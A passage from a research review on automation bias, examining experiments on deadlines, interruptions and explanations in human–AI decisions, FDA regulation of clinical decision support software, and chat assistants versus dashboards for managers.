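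One explanation is that people under a deadline tend to keep whichever answer they already have, because that is quickest. This is the advice if it is there from the start, or their own answer if they gave one first. The explanation fits the puzzle experiment, where the increase was large when the advice came first and smaller and uncertain when it came second. In the face-matching experiment, people had already answered but had unlimited time to reconsider. Their first answers were worse after a short look, so they had time and a reason to change them.

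No single experiment has confirmed this explanation across all these tasks, and it may not account for Rieger and Manzey's result. But it gives designers a reason to consider which step a deadline will shorten. A doctor who must answer first and then has three seconds to read the AI's advice may ignore good advice, while one who sees the advice immediately may accept bad advice.

### Workload and interruptions in prescribing

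People can be under pressure even without a deadline. A high workload gives them more to keep in mind, and an interruption makes them switch tasks and then find their place again. Either could stop someone from finishing checking the automated advice.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested both on 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training. Each student worked through nine cases in a simulated prescribing system, entering a list of medicines for each patient. Every list included one medicine that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The system gave no alerts in three cases, correctly flagged the unsafe medicine in three, and in the other three did not flag the unsafe medicine but falsely flagged a safe one.

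The researchers warned students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to check the built-in drug reference, which was always right. For each kind of alert, one case was simple, with three medicines and six pieces of information. Another was equally simple but included an interruption. The third was more complex, with eight medicines and 17 pieces of information.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
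|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescribed the unsafe medicine** | | | |
| Simple case | 46% | 8% | 79% |
| Simple case with interruption | 55% | 8% | 79% |
| Complex case | 48% | 9% | 75% |
| **Withheld the safe medicine** | | | |
| Simple case | 3% | 4% | 69% |
| Simple case with interruption | 6% | 1% | 59% |
| Complex case | 13% | 10% | 64% |

The accuracy of the alerts affected students' errors far more than the working conditions did. Correct alerts prevented most of the dangerous prescriptions, while wrong ones led to many more omission and commission errors. Neither the interruption nor the extra complexity significantly changed how often students made errors after wrong alerts.

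The experiment does not establish that interruptions are harmless. Students had no deadline, and the screen still showed their half-finished orders when they returned, so they could easily resume. Lyell and colleagues suggest that these on-screen cues may have prevented any harm. If so, keeping unfinished work on the screen is a simple protection, though the experiment did not compare screens with and without this feature. The researchers had also chosen the number of students to detect differences of 25 points or more. Without alerts, the share of unsafe medicines that students missed was about 9 points higher when they were interrupted, a difference that was not significant but would matter on a ward.

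The interruption also shows how many students opened the drug reference, because it appeared only when they did. It required them to find and remember three pieces of information to calculate a dose. In the interrupted cases, 84 of the 120 students opened the reference when there were no alerts, and 116 did when the alerts were wrong. Wrong alerts therefore seem to have made students more likely to look something up, yet 79% of those 116 still prescribed the unsafe medicine. Many of them probably looked up the medicine named in the alert rather than the one it had missed. A false alert can do harm even when the user checks, because it directs their attention to the wrong place.

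It is harder to explain why 59% of the same students withheld the safe medicine, since the reference would have shown that it was safe. Some may have looked up something else, and others may have read the entry without taking it in, like the students in the life-support experiment who opened every reading they needed and still missed the error.

The comparison between simple and complex cases provides almost no evidence about workload, because the complex cases were not much harder. Without alerts, students prescribed the unsafe medicine in 48% of complex cases and 46% of simple ones. Both rates are high, so even the simple cases were evidently difficult.

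Lyell and colleagues contrast their result with a 2007 experiment by Bailey and Scerbo, in which more demanding monitoring did reduce performance. The easier task in that experiment was to watch gauges with the danger zones marked. The harder one was to watch raw numbers and remember the limits for four kinds of reading. A longer list of medicines adds work, but the user can deal with the items one at a time, whereas having to remember the limits makes every check harder. This may be why the results differed, and it suggests that designers can reduce workload by displaying the normal range beside each value.

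Neither experiment recreates a busy ward, where a junior doctor may have a deadline, several patients and repeated interruptions at once. The students were also inexperienced prescribers, and their mistakes in the simulation could not harm patients.

### How the FDA regulates aids for urgent decisions

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a lack of time as a reason for closer regulation. A 2016 law exempts some decision aids for health professionals from regulation as medical devices if they meet four criteria. The third requires the software to support professionals or give them recommendations, which the agency takes to exclude software that directs their judgement. The fourth requires that professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

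FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. Under the previous version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third criterion, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). FDA now considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead.

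At a public briefing in March, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials argued that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, because the user doesn't have enough time to consider other information.

The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the overall approach to time-critical decisions remains the same. But the move does affect some software for urgent decisions. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements on software that fails the third criterion by giving a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software for urgent decisions that fails the fourth criterion therefore doesn't qualify.

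The FDA guidance gives pairs of examples in which urgency changes the result:

| Agency does not intend to enforce device requirements | Agency regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future heart attacks and similar events from a few routine measurements | Predicts the same risk for the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury or in another emergency |
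| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, to help with planning | Predicts death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to prompt immediate action |

(The first column assumes that the software meets the other criteria.)

These examples are clear, but the guidance doesn't define "time-critical", as Covington points out. A developer whose software predicts a patient's risk over the next week can't tell from the examples which column the software belongs in.

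These experiments only partly support the agency's claim that urgency increases automation bias. In the puzzle experiment, people under time pressure followed more poor advice when they saw the advice first. But the face-matching and pathology experiments showed no clear increase in how often people accepted errors, and Cao and colleagues usually found that people relied less on advice when they had less time to revise their answers.

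The fourth criterion, whether a professional can review the basis for a recommendation, has a better justification that doesn't depend on people becoming more trusting. Someone without enough time can't do that review, however sceptical they are. Hua and colleagues' participants couldn't check the system's advice either, because they could not look at the faces again. Their best policy was to follow the system every time, so their accuracy would have depended entirely on how good it was. When users can't check an aid, there is a strong case for having someone else test it before they use it.

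Regulating the software as a device doesn't guarantee that it will be tested realistically. If doctors in a trial have as long as they like to examine each recommendation, they will probably catch errors they would miss in an emergency. A developer can make the trial more realistic by giving doctors only the time they would have at work.

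## Whether explanations help users catch errors

The FDA's fourth criterion rests on the assumption that a professional who can see the basis for a recommendation can judge whether it is right. Explanation interfaces, which display reasons, evidence or highlighted inputs along with an AI system's output, depend on the same assumption. Their designers hope that a wrong answer will come with a visibly bad reason. In most experiments, explanations have not helped people catch errors. The main exceptions are tasks in which the explanation let people quickly check the answer itself.

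### What each kind of explanation lets a user check

| Kind of explanation | Example | What the user can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted inputs | The words in a review, or the measurements from a patient, that most influenced the system | Whether the system responded to something irrelevant | Whether the relevant inputs add up to the right answer |
| Written reasons | A short argument for one answer to a logic question | Whether each step follows, if the user knows the subject | Whether an equally good argument exists for another answer |
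| Similar cases | Earlier patients who resemble this one, and what happened to them | Whether the resemblance is real | Whether this patient differs in some way that matters |
| Contrast with another answer | The evidence that a review is positive beside the evidence that it is negative | Which answer the displayed evidence favours | Whether the system has left something out |
| Links to evidence | The sentence in an encyclopedia that gives a person's birthplace | Whether the source supports the answer | Whether the source is right |

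Highlighting parts of the input is the most common kind of explanation in experiments. Highlights mainly describe how the system reached its answer, which may not help the user see whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of a program that wrongly classes a film review as positive. The program highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects but not the damning conclusion further down. The praise is real and did influence the program, so a reader who looks only at the highlights finds nothing wrong.

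An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the system reached its answer. Fok and Weld argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. A list of all the numerical weights in a large model is faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. A system could also find an answer one way and justify it another way, much as a mathematician may guess a result and prove it later. The justification would still be useful if the user could use it to confirm the answer.

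Faithful explanations are more useful to engineers, who look for faults that affect many cases, though doctors can sometimes use them too. If a program diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, the doctor has a good reason to doubt the diagnosis. But programs often give plausible reasons for wrong answers and sometimes give bad reasons for right ones. A doctor who rejects a diagnosis because of a bad reason may be rejecting the right diagnosis, and either way has to start again without help.

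### When explanations make advice more persuasive

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. In most of them, the AI was much better at the task than people, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In Lai and Tan's experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, for example, people who saw the AI's advice and explanations scored 75%, while the AI alone scored 87%.

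In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 online participants either judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered 20 law-school admission questions. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the law-school questions. Participants learned after each question whether they had been right.

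On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw highlights for that answer scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

On the beer reviews and law-school questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to do better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a gain of 1 percentage point on those would cancel out a loss of about 5 points on the eight it got wrong. People could therefore become much worse at catching errors without any change in their total score.

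On the book reviews, by contrast, when the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to distrust it. They write in their abstract that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. That pattern did not hold in every task.

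The law-school explanations were a hard test of whether users could catch errors, because a researcher wrote a supporting argument for every wrong answer, in the same tone and at about the same length as the arguments for right answers. Someone who couldn't solve the question would have found little in the argument to show that the answer was wrong.

The explanations may also have had little to add because the confidence scores already showed participants where most of the errors were likely to be. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 with the higher confidence scores and on only 18 of the other 25.

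The AI was based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and the highlights came from LIME, a 2016 method that estimates which words influenced an output. Current systems are far more capable, but the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy and wrote some of the explanations themselves, so the system's age matters less than in a test of the AI alone. Chen and colleagues' more recent experiment with tutors similarly found that written reasoning made people follow both right and wrong advice more often.

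Highlights on medical images have not helped much more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone and 87.7% accurate with the AI's prediction. When they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the prediction, their accuracy was 88.5%, an increase that was not statistically significant. The neurosurgeons always saw the map last, so this small gain could have come from another look at the scan.

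Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested what happens when a model leaves out a specific kind of risk. They asked 23 health professionals whether to admit ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A decision aid called CORONET scored each patient's risk from COVID-19 but did not account for cancer emergencies. In two cases it recommended sending home a patient who needed admission because of recent chemotherapy.

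For the first five patients, the professionals saw only the recommendation and the score. For the other five, they also saw a chart of the measurements that raised or lowered the score, and a plot of earlier patients that showed some of the model's past mistakes. Wysocki and colleagues report that the explanations reduced automation bias, but that some participants relied too much on the model because the explanation seemed to confirm what they already thought.

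The experiment's design makes it hard to tell which effect was stronger. Each half had only one wrong recommendation, each for a different patient, and the explanations always came in the second half, so the patient or practice could account for a difference between the halves. The chart plausibly helped some people, since a doctor who reads a list of what the model considered may notice that chemotherapy isn't on it. But the explanations did not significantly improve participants' ratings of their own understanding of the model.

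### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People might not use an explanation to catch errors if checking it takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests.

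In the first study, all 340 participants saw the AI's suggested exit, and half also saw a highlighted path leading to it. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. On large mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. The paper gives the effect on wrong answers as 1.74, apparently in log-odds, which would mean the odds of accepting a wrong answer were nearly six times as high without the path.

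This makes sense because people can solve a small maze almost at a glance and don't need help to check the answer. In a large maze, they have to search for the route themselves to check an exit, unless a highlighted path lets them just follow the line and see whether it crosses any walls.

In the second study, another 170 people were given the same kind of path, but in written directions such as "left, up, right". They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw a highlighted path, and about as many as people who saw no path. The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but people had to trace each step through the maze.

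In the third study, Vasconcelos and colleagues made the error even easier to see by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this display accepted a wrong answer. Each person was shown only three wrong answers, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several per cent.

The blue path also has a practical problem, because the software can only draw it by detecting where the path crosses a wall. A real system could then reject the path and look for another, so the user would never need to see the error. The same objection applies whenever software can do the check as well as a person can. Explanations are more useful when the person can tell something the system can't, such as whether a quoted source is trustworthy.

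The other two studies varied the reward and measured how much people valued the explanations. People accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned a bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent. They also put a higher monetary value on explanations when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

These results fit the simple model of checking, in which people check when they expect the benefit to exceed the effort. But a highlighted path also makes an error easier to notice once someone looks for it, so the results don't show that effort is the only factor. The mazes were also an unusually favourable case, because they required no expertise and every error was visible on the screen.

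### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld argue from such results that explanations help people make better decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Their standard for "better" is complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

A large maze is like some problems in computer science that are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding a route may take a long search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. The AI can search for a route, and the person can check it.

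With perfect checking, even a very inaccurate AI can help. Suppose someone sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time, while the AI is right only 10% of the time. If the explanations let the person recognise every right answer, they can accept those answers and handle the remaining images alone. With a for the AI's accuracy and h for the person's:

joint accuracy = a + (1 − a) × h = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

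The formula assumes that the images the AI gets wrong are no harder for the person than the images it gets right. If that is true, an AI and a person who are each right 80% of the time could together be right 96% of the time.

To support the argument, Fok and Weld sorted 29 published comparisons by whether the explanations allowed verification:

| | Number of comparisons | Did people and the AI together beat both alone? |
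|---|---|---|
| Explanation did not allow verification | 21 | No |
| Explanation did not allow verification | 3 | Yes, but they also did so with only the AI's answer and confidence |
| Explanation allowed verification | 5 | Yes |

The five successes involved mazes, trivia questions, questions that people could answer from Wikipedia, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. Two of the three cases in the middle row came from experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

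The perfect split is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld were sorting published experiments and could know the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. The tasks also differed in other ways. Trivia questions have definite answers that people can look up, while many of the failures involved predicting, for example, whether someone would reoffend or what their income was.

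The maze studies are a better test because they varied the explanation while keeping the task and the AI the same. They support a narrower version of the argument, that an explanation helps only if it saves a substantial part of the work of checking. Written directions made it possible to verify the path but didn't help, and neither did a highlighted path when the maze was easy to solve anyway.

Fok and Weld treat verifiability, or how easily an explanation lets people check an answer, as a matter of degree. This is reasonable, but it makes their argument harder to refute, because defenders can always reply that a failed explanation did not make checking easy enough. Researchers could avoid this problem by first measuring how long people take to check an answer, and how many errors they find, with and without the explanation. They could then use those measurements to predict which explanations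 will improve decisions.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) adds some support. The experiment tracked where people looked while they judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. The AI was right on 18 images and wrong on six. The experiment found evidence that verifiable explanations helped people check the evidence in the image. But the AI gave every participant the same answer on a given X-ray, so the effect of its errors is hard to separate from the difficulty of those images. Looking at the evidence also doesn't guarantee that people will catch an error, as the students in the life-support experiment showed.

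For some decisions, no explanation can make the answer verifiable. A judge can't check whether a defendant will reoffend, even with a complete and faithful account of how the system made its prediction. The judge can check whether the system used the correct facts about the case, but otherwise has to rely on the system's record in similar cases and on well-calibrated confidence figures.

### Averages across many experiments

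*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. A positive value means that people and AI together did better than the comparison.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
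|---|---|---|
| People with AI against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – when the task was to choose between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – when the task was to create something, such as text | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – when people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – when the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

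On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In a bird identification task studied by Cabrera and colleagues, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI alone was 73% accurate, and together they reached 90%. When judging fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

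Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference to the results, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers give both less attention. The finding is a good reason to doubt that adding just any explanation will help, but it is much weaker evidence about the best explanations, because the analysis grouped useful and useless ones together. In Fok and Weld's table, only five of the 29 comparisons involved explanations that let users verify the advice, and an average over a similar mixture would mostly reflect explanations that didn't. Likewise, an average can't separate the effect of well-calibrated confidence figures from that of misleading ones.

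The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so the AI systems in them are at least three years old. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks. If the pattern in the table still holds, leaving the final choice to a person will reduce accuracy in more cases than it did when the experiments were done. That would make it more important for people to recognize when the AI is wrong.

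A new analysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), suggests that explanations may need time to work. It found that only ten of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment had 30 cases, no practice and no feedback, so participants had little chance to learn what a bad explanation looked like.

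When people received explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (a difference of −0.31, 95% credible interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they received both, the average difference favored the combination, but the interval included zero (0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. The researchers conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is.

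That is plausible, but the evidence is correlational, because none of the experiments compared the same task with and without feedback. The average with feedback comes from only 24 results. Bansal and colleagues' experiment fits the criteria for the meta-analysis, and its 11 conditions with explanations would make up nearly half of those results. Participants who saw explanations beat both the AI and people working alone, but participants who had the AI's advice without explanations did about as well. The AI was also about as accurate as the participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that the relative accuracy of people and AI matters a great deal. The new analysis gave similar results after adjusting for each of the meta-analysis's other factors, but these adjustments are uncertain with so few results.

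Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies from 2015 to April 2025, with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable to users but often fail to improve accuracy or reduce automation bias. Explanations that were very technical, demanding or simplistic could increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who knew little about AI.

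This is consistent with the meta-analysis, but the review covers only part of the research. It excluded conference papers, the format in which Bansal and colleagues and many other computer scientists publish their experiments. It also selected studies that focused on automation bias or overreliance, so it provides less evidence on whether explanations help people accept good advice they would otherwise reject.

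### Alternatives to recommending and explaining

Some researchers think systems should not recommend one answer and then give reasons for it, because this encourages the user to judge that answer instead of comparing the possibilities. The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed evaluative AI, which instead presents evidence on several options without recommending one.

Fok and Weld's maze example is an argument for this approach. Suppose a user has to choose the nearest of three exits. Showing a path to the AI's preferred exit doesn't help, because the user can't tell whether another exit is nearer. Showing the shortest path to each exit would make the comparison easy. Fok and Weld predict, but did not test, that only the display with all three paths would let people with the AI's advice outperform both people alone and the AI alone. Many real decisions also require comparing options. A doctor,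 for example, usually wants to know which treatment is best, not just whether one could work.

Bansal and colleagues tested a limited version of evaluative AI. One of their displays still recommended an answer, but it highlighted the evidence for that answer and for the runner-up in different colours. In a pilot with beer reviews, people who saw both sets of highlights were less likely to follow wrong answers than people who saw evidence for only one answer, but they also did worse when the AI was right. In the main experiment, people's accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays.

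The researchers also tried showing the second set of highlights only when the AI was less confident. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. The second set of highlights may have shown them that the evidence was mixed without helping them decide which answer it supported.

Users may like an explanation without making better decisions with it. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw one of three kinds of explanation for an AI's reading. One was an image altered just enough to change the AI's answer, and the other two highlighted parts of the original. Participants who saw the altered images rated their understanding, trust and satisfaction higher, but those ratings can't show whether they would have caught more errors. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, 70%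 of participants found the AI useful on beer reviews when they saw highlights chosen by an expert in a display that adapted to the AI's confidence. Among those who saw only the AI's answer and confidence, 57% found it useful. The two groups were about equally accurate.

In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) divide AI advice into pieces of information they call reasoning cues. A cue might be an unusual feature of the case, the predicted risk under a particular treatment, or how often other doctors chose that treatment. They argue that conventional aids tend to be most accurate on straightforward cases, where experts need them least.

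To see how cues affect reasoning, researchers first observed six intensive-care teams. They then asked 25 doctors to think aloud about four real cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each doctor had an AI display for three of the cases but not the fourth. The seven displays used various combinations of eight cues, all based on records of similar patients.

Merely mentioning an option seemed to make doctors more likely to consider it. In one case, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine of those prescribed them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With such small groups, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, but the doctors' comments also suggest that the displays had an effect. One doctor said they would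 not have thought of diuretics without the display unless the patient's breathing had got worse.

Another cue flagged a patient's history of heart-valve disease, a possible reason to limit fluids. It prompted four of the five doctors who saw it to look for more information about her heart, and they concluded that the old problem had gone away and she could tolerate more fluid. The cue was useful because it gave them something to investigate, even though it had seemed to favour limiting fluids.

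Cues can also mislead. In four cases, doctors dropped a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it for similar patients. This comparison might correct a mistake, but it might also discourage a good decision in an unusual case. The similar patients all came from one American medical centre, where local habits may have influenced treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues studied how the doctors reasoned but did not score their decisions, since the best treatment for such patients is often unknown. A trial would be needed to find out whether cues improve decisions as well as change them.

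Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding "epistemic friction" in two ways. Reflection machines prompt users to think critically about their decision, and defeaters give them reasons to doubt the system's advice. Both could help a user who has seen contrary evidence and still trusts the system, like the nurse who trusted the dispensing cabinet. The paper makes a philosophical case for these tools, and their effect on decisions still needs to be tested.

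The main objection to all these alternatives is that they require more work from users. Weighing evidence for three options may take longer than checking a single answer, and the maze studies suggest that people rely on the AI more when checking takes more effort. Evaluative AI gives users no recommendation, but they could still choose whichever option has the longest list of evidence. Some doctors in the sepsis study objected to the extra reading. One asked why they should "even have to look at" options that no reasonable doctor would choose.

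Romeo and Conti, however, recommend explanations that require active engagement, because people who put more effort into verification were less complacent about wrong advice. A designer can require a check and still make it easy by putting the relevant evidence where the user can find it quickly. Fok and Weld suggest a similar combination, in which verifiable explanations reduce the burden of cognitive forcing.

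Buçinca and colleagues propose using cognitive forcing only when the AI is uncertain. Asking people to compare both sides only in those cases would reduce the extra work further. In each set of reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half where it was less confident. People who compared both sides only on that half would have had a chance to catch those seven errors with about half the work.

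## Chat assistants and AI agents

A chat assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. It can produce most of these displays on request, such as recommending an answer, giving reasons for it, arguing the other side or listing the evidence without a verdict.

This flexibility removes some of the structure that earlier aids had. A cockpit can show the status of the aircraft and a recommended action on separate displays, but a chat assistant often puts both in one paragraph. Suppose a loan officer reads that an applicant's income fell in March, that the business is therefore unstable and that the bank should refuse the loan. The officer can check the fall in income against the bank statements. Calling the business unstable is an interpretation, and a seasonal business might have the same dip every year. Whether to refuse the loan also depends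 on how much risk the bank accepts. All three claims are written with the same confidence, so the officer has to separate the evidence from the interpretation and the recommendation.

The user's questions also shape the advice. If the officer asks why the applicant is a bad risk, the assistant will probably list reasons for refusing. In the trial that compared consulting an AI before and after forming a diagnosis, the AI's list was much more likely to include the doctor's own diagnoses if the doctor had typed them in first. Unlike an alarm, a chat assistant usually produces nothing until someone asks. A user who doesn't suspect a problem may never ask about it, which is another way omission errors can happen.

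A language model's explanation of its answer is also generated text, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, therefore treats the explanation as another output that someone has to evaluate. Greengrass contrasts this with an established clinical score, whose rules a doctor can read directly as part of checking the result.

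A language model's errors are also harder to anticipate because they vary more, so users have more trouble learning where to look for them. A face-recognition system can wrongly report a match or a mismatch. A language model can get a number wrong, leave out an exception, invent a source or answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked.

*Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had directly tested whether fluent writing makes wrong advice more convincing, though it calls this common concern plausible. A direct test would give people the same wrong advice in fluent and in clumsy wording. Experiments in which people follow a chat assistant's mistakes don't isolate the effect of fluency, because people also follow mistakes from systems that only display a label.

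### Chat or dashboard?

Factory managers usually get their data from dashboards of charts and tables. A chat assistant could save them from searching these for the right figure. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 20 people, 18 of whom had a background in computer science, each used both interfaces to complete four simulated industrial tasks. The results suggested that chat gave more direct access to information, while the dashboard remained useful for getting an overview and checking answers.

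The same group then ran a larger experiment with people closer to the real users. In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), Figliè, Caputo and colleagues recruited managers in manufacturing and related industries through Prolific and included 134 of them in the analysis. Each used either a dashboard or a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Both tools gave access to the same year of invented factory data.

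The managers completed three tasks in order of difficulty. The easiest was to find the day with the lowest consumption, and the others required combining more information. The researchers scored the answers against criteria they had set in advance and measured effort with a standard questionnaire on mental workload.

| | Score, chat | Score, dashboard | Time, chat | Time, dashboard | Extra workload with dashboard |
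|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest task | 93% | 86% | 81 s | 118 s | 1.74 |
| Middle task | 87% | 83% | 209 s | 181 s | 0.91 |
| Hardest task | 47% | 50% | 380 s | 339 s | 0.78 |

(The last column is on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, where 0 would mean no difference.)

Chat was clearly faster than the dashboard on the easiest task. It was slower on average on the other two, though chance could explain those differences. Across all three tasks, accuracy scores averaged 76% with chat and 73% with the dashboard, not a significant difference. But chat's lead in accuracy shrank significantly from the easiest task to the hardest.

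The managers found chat less demanding throughout. Figliè and colleagues estimate that this advantage fell by about half as the tasks got harder but remained statistically significant on the hardest task, although they write in their discussion that it disappeared. Their 95% confidence interval for chat's lead in accuracy on the easiest task runs from 2 to 13 points, which conflicts with their statement in the discussion that neither interface was reliably more accurate on any single task.

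The results on the hardest task show why an aid should not be judged by how easy it feels to use. Chat users reported less effort than dashboard users but scored no better, and both groups lost about half the marks.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that chat suits direct requests, while a dashboard suits comparisons because it keeps many values in view. A chat user comparing several figures may have to remember them or scroll back through earlier answers. This fits the earlier finding that monitoring gets harder when people have to remember the limits for each reading. Similarly, in a 2003 experiment by Speier and Morris, people made more accurate decisions with a text interface on simple tasks and with a visual one on complex tasks.

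The order of the tasks makes this explanation less certain. Everyone did the easiest task first, so dashboard users may have caught up partly because they had learned to use the screen. Also, of the 234 people who entered the main study, 100 dropped out or were excluded, many after the researchers had assigned them an interface. If the two interfaces led different kinds of people to leave, the groups were no longer fully comparable.

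Chat might help most when users are uncomfortable with data. Among managers who rated their own data skills lowest, chat users scored about 12 points higher than dashboard users (95% confidence interval 4 to 22). However, the planned comparison between managers with the highest and lowest ratings was not significant.

### What managers say they would rely on

After each task, the managers rated how likely they were to make a decision based solely on the interface's information. Chat users and dashboard users did not differ significantly. Chat users were more willing than dashboard users to rely on their interface after verifying its information with another analytical tool, but not more willing after getting a colleague's opinion.

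These ratings measure how much people say they would rely on the assistant. The experiment did not record whether the managers accepted or rejected individual pieces of advice, so we can't tell whether they caught the assistant's mistakes. People's behaviour can also differ from what they say. In the experiment by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists gave AI advice low ratings, but their behaviour didn't match those ratings.

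The researchers recommend combining chat with charts and evidence that users can verify. For example, a manager could ask which machine uses the most energy and see the answer beside a chart of all the machines. This seems sensible, but none of the managers used a combined interface, and managers might read the answer and skip the chart.

### Summaries or details during a search

An assistant can also help people keep track of evidence without recommending anything. Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, tested one that summarised the notes users typed into it. The assistant used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It gave some participants a gist, a short statement of how the options compared overall, and gave others a detailed summary that preserved specific facts. After each summary, it asked participants what mattered most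 to them or what they still needed to know.

In the main experiment, 54 people worked through three invented scenarios, choosing between two options in each. Each option had 25 pieces of information, which participants uncovered one click at a time. They started with 120 points, lost 3 for each piece they uncovered and gained 50 for choosing the better option. A third of the participants had no assistant. In one scenario, the most important information came first. In another, a moderately important piece came early and the most important ones later, so that people who stopped too soon would miss them. In the third, the order was random.

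People who had the assistant chose the better option about 18 percentage points more often. Most of this gain came when the order was random. Choices were equally accurate overall with the gist and the detailed summary, but they were more accurate with the gist when the order was random. People who received the gist were also more confident than those who received the detailed summary.

People with the assistant uncovered about nine more pieces of information and lost about 28 points by doing so. Their chance of winning 50 points rose by 18 percentage points, which is worth only 9 points on average. So under the experiment's rules, the assistant seems to have made people's choices more accurate but led them to lose more points searching than they gained from the added accuracy. Bonuses for identifying the most important pieces could have made up some of the loss. The balance would also be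 different for a choice of medical treatment, where a mistake matters much more than an hour of extra reading.

Quan and Chin suggest that the gist helped people stop searching at the right time, but their figures barely support this. In the two scenarios with a structured order, 44% of people given the gist and 42% of those given the details stopped within the range the researchers considered best. In an earlier version of the experiment, 54 other people chose between flats, shares or medicines. The difference was larger in one scenario, but it was not significant either.

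It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the language model. Participants with the assistant wrote notes and answered questions about their priorities, while the control group did neither. Writing notes could have helped even if the assistant had not summarised them. A fairer control group would have had a notepad and the same questions.

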